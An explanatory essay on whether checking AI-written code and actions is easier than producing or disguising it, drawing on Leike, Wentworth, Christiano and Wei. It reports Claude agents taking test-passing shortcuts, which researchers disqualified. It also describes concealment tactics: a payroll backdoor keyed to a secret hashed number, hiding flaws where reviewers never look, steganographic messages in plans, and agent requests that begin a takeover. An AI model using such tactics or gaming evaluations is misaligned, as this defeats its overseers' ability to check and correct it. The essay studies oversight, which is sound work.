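# Is checking easier than disguising? The evaluation-generation gap and the oversight of AI-written code and actions

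## Code and actions that no person can check in full

The evaluation-generation gap is the difference in skill or effort between producing an output and judging it. Some researchers call it the generation-verification gap. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check, so its gap is wide. AI safety researchers care about the gap because AI systems now write code and carry out tasks faster than people can review them. If judging is much easier than producing, people could keep control of work they could never have done themselves. If it is easier only for some kinds of work, a human reviewer's approval is less reliable than it seems.

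Here, the generator is the AI system that writes the code or takes the action. The evaluator is whoever judges the result, whether a person, another AI system or both. A reviewer is an evaluator that reads proposed changes to code.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes a common example in this literature, in which an assistant more capable than any person generates a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, so asking the assistant would not solve the problem. In a harder version on OpenAI's page about its research plans, the system writes the code in a new programming language it invented.

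The example combines two difficulties. The first is length, since one person reading 300 lines an hour would need more than 400 working days to read a million lines. The second is that Burns and colleagues had in mind code that people cannot follow however long they look. More staff would help mainly with the first.

### How much AI already writes and does

AI developers already report large volumes of AI-written code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company also said that the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put Claude's share of merged code at over 80%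 for May. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

All these figures come from the companies themselves and are uncertain. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution". Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that several of its operating metrics have not been verified by a third party. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called the 75% "meaningless" because, he said, AI now influences every part of the code the company touches (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

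AI agents, models that work through a task by running commands and using tools, are also taking more actions, and much of what they do leaves no orderly file for a reviewer to read. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, by the company's own count. That is more than 45 hours of work each day, which is more than one researcher could watch as it happened. At Anthropic, agents' working hours overtook those of people in March 2026, and the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

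So human attention is already scarce. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck of AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in that position can slow down, have machines do some of the reviewing, or approve work that nobody has properly read.

The figures show a very large amount of code, most of which someone with enough time could presumably read. Many of Anthropic's staff rate Claude's code as roughly equal to their own in quality, and one part of that rating is whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it. None of this shows that AI is already writing code that people couldn't understand even with enough time, which is the harder problem in the million-line example.

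### Why training needs a competent judge

People judge AI outputs during training as well as in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Burns and colleagues call this method very effective when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

Suppose a model writes two programs for the same job, and one of them skips a security check without the rater noticing. If the programs otherwise look alike, they get the same rating, and training does nothing to discourage the omission. Skipping the check may also make the program faster, in which case the rater prefers it and training makes the omission more likely. The model learns to write code that looks good to the rater, even if it has flaws that the rater misses.

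Scalable oversight means methods meant to help people judge AI outputs reliably when they cannot do so unaided. Anthropic sometimes uses the term more widely, for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people. Burns and colleagues mention asking models to criticise other models' outputs and using models to break a problem into simpler ones. These methods, they write, typically exploit some special structure in the problem, such as "the fact that evaluation is easier than generation". In their own experiments, they instead trained a strong model on a weaker one's labels, hoping it would outperform the weaker model.

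That phrase presents the claim as a fact, and Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, has defended it as a general principle. Other researchers doubt that it holds in general. A few ideas from computer science make the disagreement easier to follow.

### A puzzle with a quick check

Take the numbers 12, 19, 27, 35, 41, 58, 66 and 73. Do any of them add up to exactly 150?

Finding out takes some work, since eight numbers allow 255 different selections. But anyone given the answer "19, 58 and 73" can confirm it in seconds. Those three numbers are a witness, which is a short piece of evidence that makes a claim quick to check. With sixty numbers there are more than a billion billion selections, yet confirming a proposed one still takes at most 59 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but nobody has found one that is fast on every list when the numbers can have very many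 digits.

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems by how quickly they can be solved and how quickly their answers can be checked. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check within such a limit, and in which no false witness passes the check when the answer is "no". Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can solve the problem itself and ignore the witness. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, but most computer scientists believe that they differ. If they do, some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

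If someone claims that a program crashes, the witness is an input that crashes it, and the evaluator only has to run the program once to check. The opposite claim, that the program never crashes, is much harder to support, because a thousand successful runs don't rule out a crash on the next one. A machine-checked proof could show that it never crashes, but somebody has to produce the proof and a precise statement of what the program must and must not do.

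The puzzle is a limited model of code review. P and NP concern how the work grows on the hardest cases as inputs get longer, so they don't directly imply how long an engineer needs to review a 200-line change. The notion of a witness still applies to code review, as does the question of who has it.

### Counting what a reviewer finds

Most reviewers do not have concrete proof of every flaw they suspect, so they miss some real flaws and report some that do not exist.

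Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes to a codebase contain one flaw each. A reviewer flags 40 changes, 15 of which are flawed. Its recall, the share of flaws it finds, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of flagged changes that are flawed, is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. The reviewer misses five flaws and raises 25 false alarms.

High precision or high recall alone doesn't show that a reviewer is useful. A reviewer can reach perfect recall by flagging every change, which is useless, or perfect precision by flagging one glaring error and missing nineteen other flaws. Anthropic studied past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that automated review by Claude of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. This figure measures recall on bugs that good engineers had missed. Without a count of false alarms, we can't tell how much of people's time such a reviewer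 would waste.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 4 of the 1,000 changes contained a flaw, the same reviewer, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on sound code, would find 3 of them and still raise about 25 false alarms, so its precision would drop to around 11%. This matters for sabotage, which is probably much rarer than ordinary bugs, because people who investigate one false alarm after another tend to stop investigating carefully.

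### Mistakes, shortcuts and concealed harm

A single recall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of flaw.

An honest mistake is a flaw that the generator produces by accident, such as a loop that stops one item early. It may be hard to see, but nobody has tried to hide it, and ordinary use often reveals it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes two shortcuts that satisfied a test without doing the job behind it. In the experiment, agents that were copies of Claude tried to improve a way of training a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model always to choose that answer. On a task that required predicting whether a piece of code was right, an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the result.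 The researchers detected and disqualified both entries. Somebody had to look at the method to catch them, because the shortcuts produced higher scores.

Concealed harm is a harmful feature that the generator has deliberately made to look benign to the evaluator. It may look like an honest mistake, so that a reviewer who finds it fixes the line and never learns that the generator put it there on purpose.

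Evidence about one kind of flaw is therefore a poor guide to another. Pichai reported that in the four weeks after Google gave its engineers Argon, a new AI system, they submitted 30% more changes while rollbacks fell by a third, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. A rollback is the reversal of a change already made, typically because somebody noticed a problem. The fall is decent, if early, evidence about mistakes that people notice, but it has almost no bearing on harm designed to stay hidden.

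### Making against judging, disguising against detecting

The slogan that checking is easier than making conflates two claims. The first is that judging whether an output is good is easier than making a good one. The second is that detecting that an output is bad is easier than disguising a bad one. The first claim can be true in a case where the second is false.

Suppose a company asks a generator for a payroll program. A team would need months to write one by hand, but an accountant can judge in a few days whether the generated program works. She calculates some payslips herself, compares them with the program's, and tests awkward cases such as an employee who starts mid-month.

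Now suppose the generator adds a few lines that send a payment to an outside account when the payment's 64-bit reference number equals one particular value. The accountant's tests all still pass. There are about 18 billion billion possible reference numbers, so trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years. Someone therefore has to read the code, but the generator has disguised the extra lines by putting them in a routine for handling old file formats, under a comment that gives a sensible reason for them.

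The reference number is a witness to this harm, because anyone who knew it could expose the harm by running the program once. But the generator chose the number and has no reason to reveal it. A generator can help an evaluator confirm that work is good by supplying tests, explanations or a proof. An evaluator looking for disguised harm must find the evidence without such help, and a problem's membership in NP guarantees only that a witness is quick to check once the evaluator has it.

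The payroll case is contrived, and it does not show that disguise usually succeeds. A careful reader might ask why a routine for old file formats can redirect payments at all. The company could also restrict the program to paying only accounts on an approved list, so that this particular theft would fail whether or not anyone understood the code. Detection can be easy even where judging quality is hard. An evaluator who cannot tell whether a trading strategy is good can still confirm that the program running it has no access to the customer database.

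The generator's skill also affects the two comparisons differently. A more skilled generator that is trying to help can make its work easier to judge by writing cleaner code and providing better evidence, while one that is trying to deceive uses the same skill to disguise its work.

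## The case that checking is easier than making or disguising

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, defended the evaluation-generation gap in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) as a principle that holds across many domains. His aim was limited to an AI system that could do most of the research on making AI systems behave as people intend, while people judged that research. If judging research is much easier than doing it, such a system would speed people up even if it were somewhat worse at research than they are. He claimed that people with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators", not over generators of any ability. The principle also underlies recursive reward modelling, a scheme in which AI assistants help people judge other AI systems.

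Leike also argued from research done by people alone that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution again. This is a fair point about honest colleagues, who answer questions and want their readers to understand, but it doesn't apply to an author who wants the reader to miss something.

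### The evidence from puzzles, games, phones and jobs

Leike began with formal problems. He cited the common belief that P and NP differ, and noted that checking a solution is also easier than finding one with the algorithms people have actually devised. His examples include satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true, and the search for mathematical proofs.

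Leike argues that any sport worth watching must be easier to judge than to play. Most of the audience must be able to tell who is ahead, while playing well must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. Spectators can follow the video game StarCraft by comparing the players' units and economies. Chess fits the argument less well, and Leike concedes that judging a position well can be difficult.

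Shoppers can compare smartphones far more easily than they could build one, even on vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. Employers must also judge staff with much less effort than the staff put into their work. Leike argued that if those judgements carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that didn't assess their staff would outcompete those that did.

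These examples reflect a selection effect. A sport that spectators could not follow would have no spectators, so it would never come to mind as an example. Companies likewise tend to create jobs whose results they can judge. The examples show that the gap is common in activities that people have organised around judging, which is weaker evidence about whatever work an AI system produces.

Leike's own counterexample among consumer products, nutritional supplements, is closer to the problem of concealed harm because the seller can gain from the buyer's ignorance. Supplements often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and some contain contaminants. Buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out, so they can only take the pills and see how they feel, and the market fills with poor products. For anyone without a laboratory, checking a supplement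 is harder than making one.

### What 77% agreement is worth

The most quantitative evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimated that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while judging it takes four reviewers three hours each, or 12 hours in total. Yet committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which he called "an incredibly high agreement rate".

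The figure comes from *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), in which the conference's organisers chose 10% of submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees, without telling either about the duplication. The committees agreed on 77% of the 882 papers, accepting 99 and rejecting 580, and split on the other 203.

But two committees that reject most papers will often agree even if they never read them. These committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If each had accepted papers at random at that rate, both would have accepted a given paper 5.15% of the time (0.227 × 0.227) and both would have rejected it 59.75% of the time (0.773 × 0.773), so they would have agreed 64.9% of the time. At the conference's overall acceptance rate of 25.6%, chance agreement would be 61.9%.

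So reading the papers raised agreement about 12 percentage points above chance and removed roughly a third of the disagreement that chance would produce. Leike compared the 77% favourably with the 70–80% agreement among people who rated outputs for OpenAI. If those raters were picking the better of two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement would be a stronger result than 77% at NeurIPS.

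Leike also wrote that committees agree 94% of the time on accepting papers rated for oral or spotlight presentation, the conference's top two categories. Of the 882 papers that two committees reviewed, one committee put 29 in those categories and the other put 25, with only three in common. The committees therefore agreed on 94.6% of the papers, almost entirely because neither had picked them. Random picks at the same rates would agree on 94.1%. If Leike's figure comes from this calculation, it is hardly any evidence that committees agree on which papers are best. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other chose as spotlights.

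Still, Leike had asked whether reviewers agree more often than chance would predict, and they do. In 2021, one committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other accepted, but only 15% of those that the other rejected. In the earlier run in 2014, according to *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024), both committees accepted 22 papers, where random committees would both have accepted about 10. Many of the disagreements in 2021 were also close calls, and leaving out papers that a committee had marked as borderline lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%.

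Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the people who had run the committees and found that in some of the split decisions, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered a flaw in each to be fatal. Twelve hours of reading gave reviewers useful information about quality but still left serious errors undiscovered, even though presumably few authors were trying to hide anything.

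Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, if the same polished but mistaken paper persuades them. Leike therefore limited his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He thought his evidence as a whole strongly suggested, but did not prove, that the principle holds for alignment research.

### Why disguise might be harder still

The points so far concern whether judging is easier than making. The claim that detecting harm is easier than disguising it needs a separate argument. Leike does not give one in full in the post or in his long 2023 interviews with Daniel Filan (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*) and Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The argument here is a reconstruction, based partly on his remarks there.

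An honest generator only has to write a payroll program that calculates everyone's pay correctly. The program that sends money to an outside account when one particular reference number comes up has to do this too, or the company will reject it. The theft also has to work when the number appears, and the code has to get past every check the company makes, including checks the generator doesn't know about.

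The reviewer has less to do. She only needs to find one odd detail, such as a routine for old file formats that can redirect payments. She doesn't need to discover the reference number or prove that anyone intended a theft, and she can reject the program on suspicion without learning whether the detail was harmful.

Leike comes closest to the argument on this last point. He wrote that people have to mistrust a model's research anyway and "discard it if we can't rigorously evaluate it". Elsewhere in the post he considers a model that writes code relying on some large number being prime. The model has a strong hunch that the number is prime but can offer no evidence. Leike would throw the code away, which is the right decision if the model is trying to sneak in a bug, and he would accept the loss if the hunch was correct. This rule requires the generator to show that its work is sound, so the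 evaluator no longer has to find the flaw.

Leike told Filan that being a consistent liar "is not that easy", because a model that lies only sometimes, or admits the lie when asked, reveals its dishonesty. He also wanted developers to hold back some tests from training, so that training would not select models for passing them. Filan suggested that an AI system's claim to have found a flaw might deserve more trust than its assurance that there are none, because a person can check whether the flaw is real.

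Several checks together can be much stronger than one. Suppose a company makes ten checks, each with a 20% chance of exposing the theft. If the checks fail independently, the program has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of passing all ten. If ten copies of the same AI model do the checking and share the same blind spots, that chance could stay close to 80%.

### What the argument takes for granted

There is a gap in this reasoning. The extra demands on the generator show that a disguised harmful program is harder to write than an honest one. It doesn't follow that the program is harder to write than to detect. To get that far, the argument needs further premises:

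- The harm leaves some sign in the output that the evaluator is able to recognise.
- The generator cannot predict all the checks.
- The checks do not all miss the same things.
- The evaluator can afford to reject suspicious work, so sound work must seldom look suspicious and there must be something to use in its place.
- The evaluator is not far less skilled than the generator.
- The evaluator reaches a verdict before the harm happens.

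Checks may not stay unpredictable. Leike himself told Wiblin that training on human feedback teaches a model which kinds of bugs people spot and which they miss. A model could then hide a backdoor, a secret way into a system, where reviewers have never found bugs. Tests held back from training avoid this problem, but only as long as developers don't use them in training to fix the flaws they reveal. Leike warned that training a model against tools for inspecting its internal workings would probably make the tools useless.

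Rejecting changes on suspicion can also discard a lot of good work. If a reviewer's precision is 11%, a company that rejects everything the reviewer flags loses about eight sound changes for every flawed one it stops. Leike thought such losses would be acceptable in alignment research, because a system that does the research doesn't have to compete in a market.

A system that does compete is a harder case. Leike described one to Filan, using a made-up figure of a billion dollars a week in lost revenue. Experts worry about a new AI system, but their tests are inconclusive, so they ask for another week, then another. Without proof of danger, each delay is harder to defend than the last. A rule of rejecting on suspicion then depends on who has the authority to apply it, and for how long.

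The need to do the requested job also doesn't always constrain a generator much. A skilled programmer could add lines that steal from the payroll without making any payslip less accurate or giving up anything else.

### Where Leike expects the principle to fail

Leike himself listed exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is yours. It is also easy to hash a picture of a dog, which means converting it into a short string of digits, but nobody who sees only the digits can practically recover the picture or tell that it showed a dog. Asymmetries like this make cryptography possible.

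A dishonest generator could use the same trick in the payroll program by storing only a hash of the secret reference number and having the program compare it with a hash of each payment's number. A reviewer reading the code would see that some number triggers the transfer, but if the number were long enough, she could not work out which. She might not need to, because a payroll program has no obvious reason to hide a number from its owner. Hashing therefore gives much less protection when the reviewer can reject the program for having a trigger at all than when she must find the number.

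Leike's caveat about adversarial outputs, which are built to mislead the evaluator, is more serious. He thought they may be much harder to judge than ordinary outputs, though perhaps still easier to judge than to make. Go programs that play better than any person have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, so a system can be very good at a task and still fail on hostile input. He also noted that someone who controls only the random numbers in a model's training can plant a backdoor in the model. An evaluator who had never heard of this technique could read the training code carefully and still miss the flaw, because she would not recognise the sign of it. Concealed harm is adversarial by definition, so this caveat applies to all the cases that the disguise argument is about.

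Leike also left open how much easier judging remains without feedback from the real world. Sports fans see the final score, and phone buyers can hold the phone. But if a program might contain code for breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, running it to see what happens is dangerous, so someone has to review it first. Leike suspected that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, and he cited Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of analysing programs. Where he is right, checking is no easier than making, and the AI system has saved its overseers no work.

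### Is "is this code harmful?" an easy question to check?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions for easy verification: people agree on what a good solution is, anyone can check a solution within seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse.

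Wei does not discuss harmful code, but his conditions apply to the payroll program easily enough.

| Condition | Does the program calculate pay correctly? | Is the program harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on the answer | Yes, the pay rules settle it | Yes for theft; less so for code that collects data about staff |
| A check takes seconds | Yes, once somebody has written tests | Only for someone who already has a witness |
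| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes for automated scans, no for one person's careful reading |
| The check tracks the truth | Mostly, if the tests cover awkward cases | No, because the generator shaped the code to pass |
| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by the share of correct payslips | Only by how suspicious they look |

The question of harm therefore meets the agreement condition in clear cases and the simultaneous-checking condition when scans are automated. Without a witness, it fails the other conditions. Failing to track the truth is the most damaging, because it makes meeting the other conditions much less useful. A company can run a million quick scans at once and learn almost nothing if the generator had information about what the scans look for.

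Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for many coding problems. This preparation helps the accountant check that payslips are correct, but not find the hidden trigger, because she would have to know what to test for.

One of Wei's examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. He writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify whether the site works. But the same layperson could use the site for a year without discovering that it was sending her password to a stranger. Wei also accepts that checking some tasks is little or no easier than doing them. For example, understanding someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's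 own. Leike suspects something similar about code that nobody can safely run.

If verifier's law is right, it poses a problem for oversight. AI systems should improve quickly at writing programs that pass tests, because that task meets Wei's conditions well. They should improve more slowly at recognising concealed harm, which meets the conditions poorly, unless developers create practice cases with known answers. Leike proposed creating such cases by deliberately planting flaws in code and measuring how many an evaluator finds.

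## The case that checking is not easier in general

Leike's first piece of evidence was the common belief that P and NP differ. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this belief supports a much weaker claim than people usually draw from it. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so examples from it show only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

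Wentworth thinks everyday examples, like Leike's sports and jobs, have the same bias. A commenter on his post added that engineers tend to design around anything that is hard to check. For instance, most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code that makes up a web page, because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML. They offer simpler formatting tools instead, so the hard checking problem never arises.

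None of this shows that checking is usually harder than making, but Wentworth also gives an example in which making is the easy part.

### A program that stops

His example concerns whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

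Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, which takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program would halt on that input. A programmer could then use it to write a second program, called Contrary. Given the text of some program, Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input. If the checker reports that it would halt, Contrary loops forever; otherwise, Contrary halts at once. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore loops if the checker reports that it halts, and halts if the checker reports that it loops. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

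Commenters under Wentworth's post objected that the comparison is lopsided, because the generator has to produce one program of its own choosing while the checker has to handle every program that anyone could write. One of them also noticed that "generate" changes meaning. In the puzzles that make people think of P and NP, it means finding the answer to a given question, but in the halting example it means finding a question that has a given answer.

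The second meaning is the one that matters for oversight, though. A company asks its generator to write a payroll program, not to judge whether a finished one steals, so the generator chooses which program the evaluator has to check.

A better objection is that programs that are trivial to write are also trivial to check. A program with no loops and no routines that call themselves always halts, and a reader can quickly see this. For the example to show that checking can be harder than writing, a generator must be able to easily write a program that halts but is hard to recognise as halting. Another commenter thought this should be fairly easy against any fixed checking procedure. For example, a checker that runs each program for an hour cannot confirm that a program halts if it counts for two hours before stopping.

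### Two primes multiplied together

One commenter proposed a cleaner example using semiprimes, which are products of two prime numbers. Someone can make one by multiplying two primes, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone else who sees only 8,633 has to find a factor to be sure it is a semiprime. That is quick with four digits. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product with today's computers, or a quick way to confirm that it is a semiprime without factoring it.

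But the checker struggles here only because the generator has withheld the two primes. Given them, she can quickly multiply them and confirm that each is prime, even when the numbers are very long. The primes are a witness, so the problem is in NP after all.

Suppose a dishonest generator multiplies three large primes and claims that the result is a semiprime. An evaluator who sees only the number couldn't tell that the claim is false. If she refuses to accept any number without its two prime factors, the generator cannot comply, because no two primes multiply to that number. Leike's rule of discarding whatever comes without good evidence therefore always works for semiprimes, since an honest generator can supply the two factors as a witness to any true claim. A true claim that a program contains no concealed harm may have no such witness.

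### What Rice's theorem rules out

Leike cited Rice's theorem when he suggested that finding a hidden flaw in code could be harder than rewriting the code. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result from halting to almost everything that programs do.

Some properties of a program depend only on what output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

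The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily check whether a program is longer than 300 lines or contains the word "delete". The theorem does apply to whether a program ever issues a payment to an outside account, because that concerns the program's output.

A variation on the payroll program shows why. Suppose we want to know whether a program Q halts. We could write a payroll program that runs Q, discards the result, and then issues a payment to a thief's account. This program steals if Q halts, but never reaches the payment if Q runs forever. A perfect theft detector could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

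The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular program can be checked. A commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that, for any single program, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts. The same is true of whether it steals. We may not know which answer is right, but the theorem doesn't prevent us from finding out, and programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs. The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes answers "can't tell".

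Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a program with firm limits. If a payroll program accepts only a 64-bit reference number and the company cuts off every run after one second, an algorithm can settle the question by trying every number, although the search would take far too long. So the theorem is a poor reason to think that people can't check AI-written code, and finite programs are hard to check for a different reason.

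### Proving a flaw and proving its absence

Suppose a program accepts inputs up to a fixed length and always finishes within a reasonable time, and anyone can recognise any harm a run produces. A single harmful input is then a short proof that the program has a flaw, just as an input that crashes it would be, so deciding whether such a program has a flaw is a problem in NP.

A program has no flaw only if every possible input is harmless. Computer scientists put such questions in a class called coNP, the counterpart of NP, in which every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check. For the question "Is this program free of flaws?", one harmful input proves that the answer is no, but a "yes" is not guaranteed to have a similarly short proof.

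Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then for any method of checking proofs, there are harmless programs whose shortest proof of harmlessness grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the program. Even an honest generator could not show the evaluator that such a program was safe.

A commenter on Wentworth's post applied this to a plan that might contain a message hidden by steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside something innocent, such as a picture. The commenter wrote that whether the plan is free of such a message is "more co-NPish than NP-ish". Even if the evaluator has the whole plan and it contains no hidden message, she has no easy way to confirm that.

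Computer security has long had the same asymmetry. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, quotes the researcher Cormac Herley, who wrote that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". Herley also argued that a successful attack can show that a set of protections is insufficient, but no observation can show that a protection is unnecessary, so new information only ever adds protections. If the same holds for reviewing AI-written code, the list of checks will grow with each new trick someone discovers or imagines, and nobody will be able to show that an old check has become unnecessary.

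A mathematical proof can sometimes establish what observation cannot, but writing the specification that it needs is hard in its own right.

These are worst cases, and many harmless programs do have short proofs that they are harmless. For example, a program with no means of sending a payment can't send one to a thief, and a reader may be able to confirm quickly that it has no such means. An honest generator can try to write programs like this. The coNP argument removes only the guarantee that safe code comes with evidence of its safety. Semiprimes had that guarantee, so a checker could reject unsupported work and lose little by doing so.

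### Plans in a world that responds

The same commenter under Wentworth's post thought that plans of action could be even harder to check. Checking whether a sequence of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world is "potentially more like P-space", the comment suggests. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. It includes everything in NP and coNP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger than both.

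Board games show where the extra difficulty comes from. White has a winning position if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. One winning sequence doesn't prove this, because Black might have replied differently. A proof by listing moves needs an answer to every possible reply. If Black has ten possible replies at each of eight turns, the list has to cover 100 million lines of play.

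Plans resemble games when people respond to them. Suppose an AI agent makes an ordinary request for access to a server. The request could still be the first step of a harmful strategy, depending on what the agent would do if people granted the access, refused it, or granted it for an hour and watched.

The evaluator of such a plan loses an advantage she had with code, where one run on the right input can prove the harm. For problems in PSPACE, neither "this plan is harmful" nor "this plan is safe" has a short witness in general, so she could be right that a plan is dangerous and still have no short proof to show others.

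This is also a claim about worst cases, and the commenter hedged it. People can refuse a request without proving that the plan behind it would succeed. Many harmful plans also include a step that is unacceptable by itself, such as copying passwords.

### One place to hide and many to search

The claim that a program has no flaw covers every part of it as well as every input. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, wrote in his replies to Wentworth that where checking is hard, having to check every part is almost entirely the cause. He calls this the "position of the interior". An attacker can put all its effort into hiding an attack in one place, while the defender has to spread its effort everywhere an attack might be.

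If a program has 1,000 routines and a reviewer has 500 hours, she can give each routine half an hour. A generator that spends 40 hours disguising harm in one routine has spent far less time than she has overall, but 80 times as much on that routine. She could instead choose 50 routines at random and give each of them ten hours. That improves her chances of finding harm in any routine she reads, but there is a 95% chance that the harmful routine isn't among them.

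She does better if she can narrow the search. If only 20 of the 1,000 routines can send a payment, she has 25 hours for each. But she now depends on having found every route by which money can leave, and the generator gains a great deal from any route she missed.

### Christiano's reply to Wentworth

Christiano, one of the main defenders of the view Wentworth was attacking, debated him in the comments. Christiano wrote that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from ordinary experience, not from P and NP. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought such cases were relevant to delegating work to AI because they turn up wherever people want to delegate work.

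He took the halting example to be about borderline cases. Suppose you ask someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. They can easily make one by piling the sand up to twelve inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. It halts only if the axioms contradict each other, which mathematicians doubt but can't rule out from the axioms alone. The person who asked can request another program without deciding whether this one halts.

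Wentworth answered that the real difficulty comes from adversaries. A buyer can see that a pile of sand is borderline, but an adversary searches for cases that fool both the evaluator and her tests, so she sees nothing to send back. He also thought the everyday examples rely on low standards. If missing a problem in a paper carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers, and fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if investigators are allowed to miss most of it.

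Christiano replied that if including an error in a paper carried the same sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. This is a good answer, because the evaluation-generation gap is the difference in difficulty between checking and writing, and raising the stakes makes both harder. He conceded that he was claiming only that fraudsters face a meaningful chance of being caught, not a very high one, but said that a meaningful chance is "just what we need for AI delegation".

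Whether an imperfect check is enough depends on how much harm one undetected attempt can do. Suppose reviewers have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. A generator that keeps trying will almost certainly be caught, since its chance of getting away with ten attempts in a row is under 3%. But on average it will succeed between two and three times before reviewers first catch it. A company could survive two or three stolen payments, but the same check would not be enough if the first success gave the generator control of the company's servers.

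### Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out

Christiano's main argument was that the evaluation-generation gap reappears between finding flaws and confirming them. Finding a security flaw in code can be extremely hard, but confirming a real flaw is usually quite easy once someone reports it. Christiano envisioned AI systems searching for flaws and people checking what they report.

He treated Rice's theorem the same way. If he wanted a program that halts, he would write one that obviously halts, and he would reject any program that left him unsure. Someone might still trick him with a program whose halting only looked obvious. But he strongly expected that another person could then show him the trick, and that he would agree the case was no longer obvious. As a counterexample, he asked for software with a vulnerability that people find hard to confirm even after someone has pointed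 it out.

Wentworth replied that nobody should expect to see such counterexamples even if they were common, because people would mostly fail to notice them and would have trouble verifying any they were shown. Not having seen one is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking for them in contests for writing obfuscated code. He also offered juries as indirect evidence. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests to him that jurors sometimes can't recognise a hole in one lawyer's case even when the other lawyer points it out.

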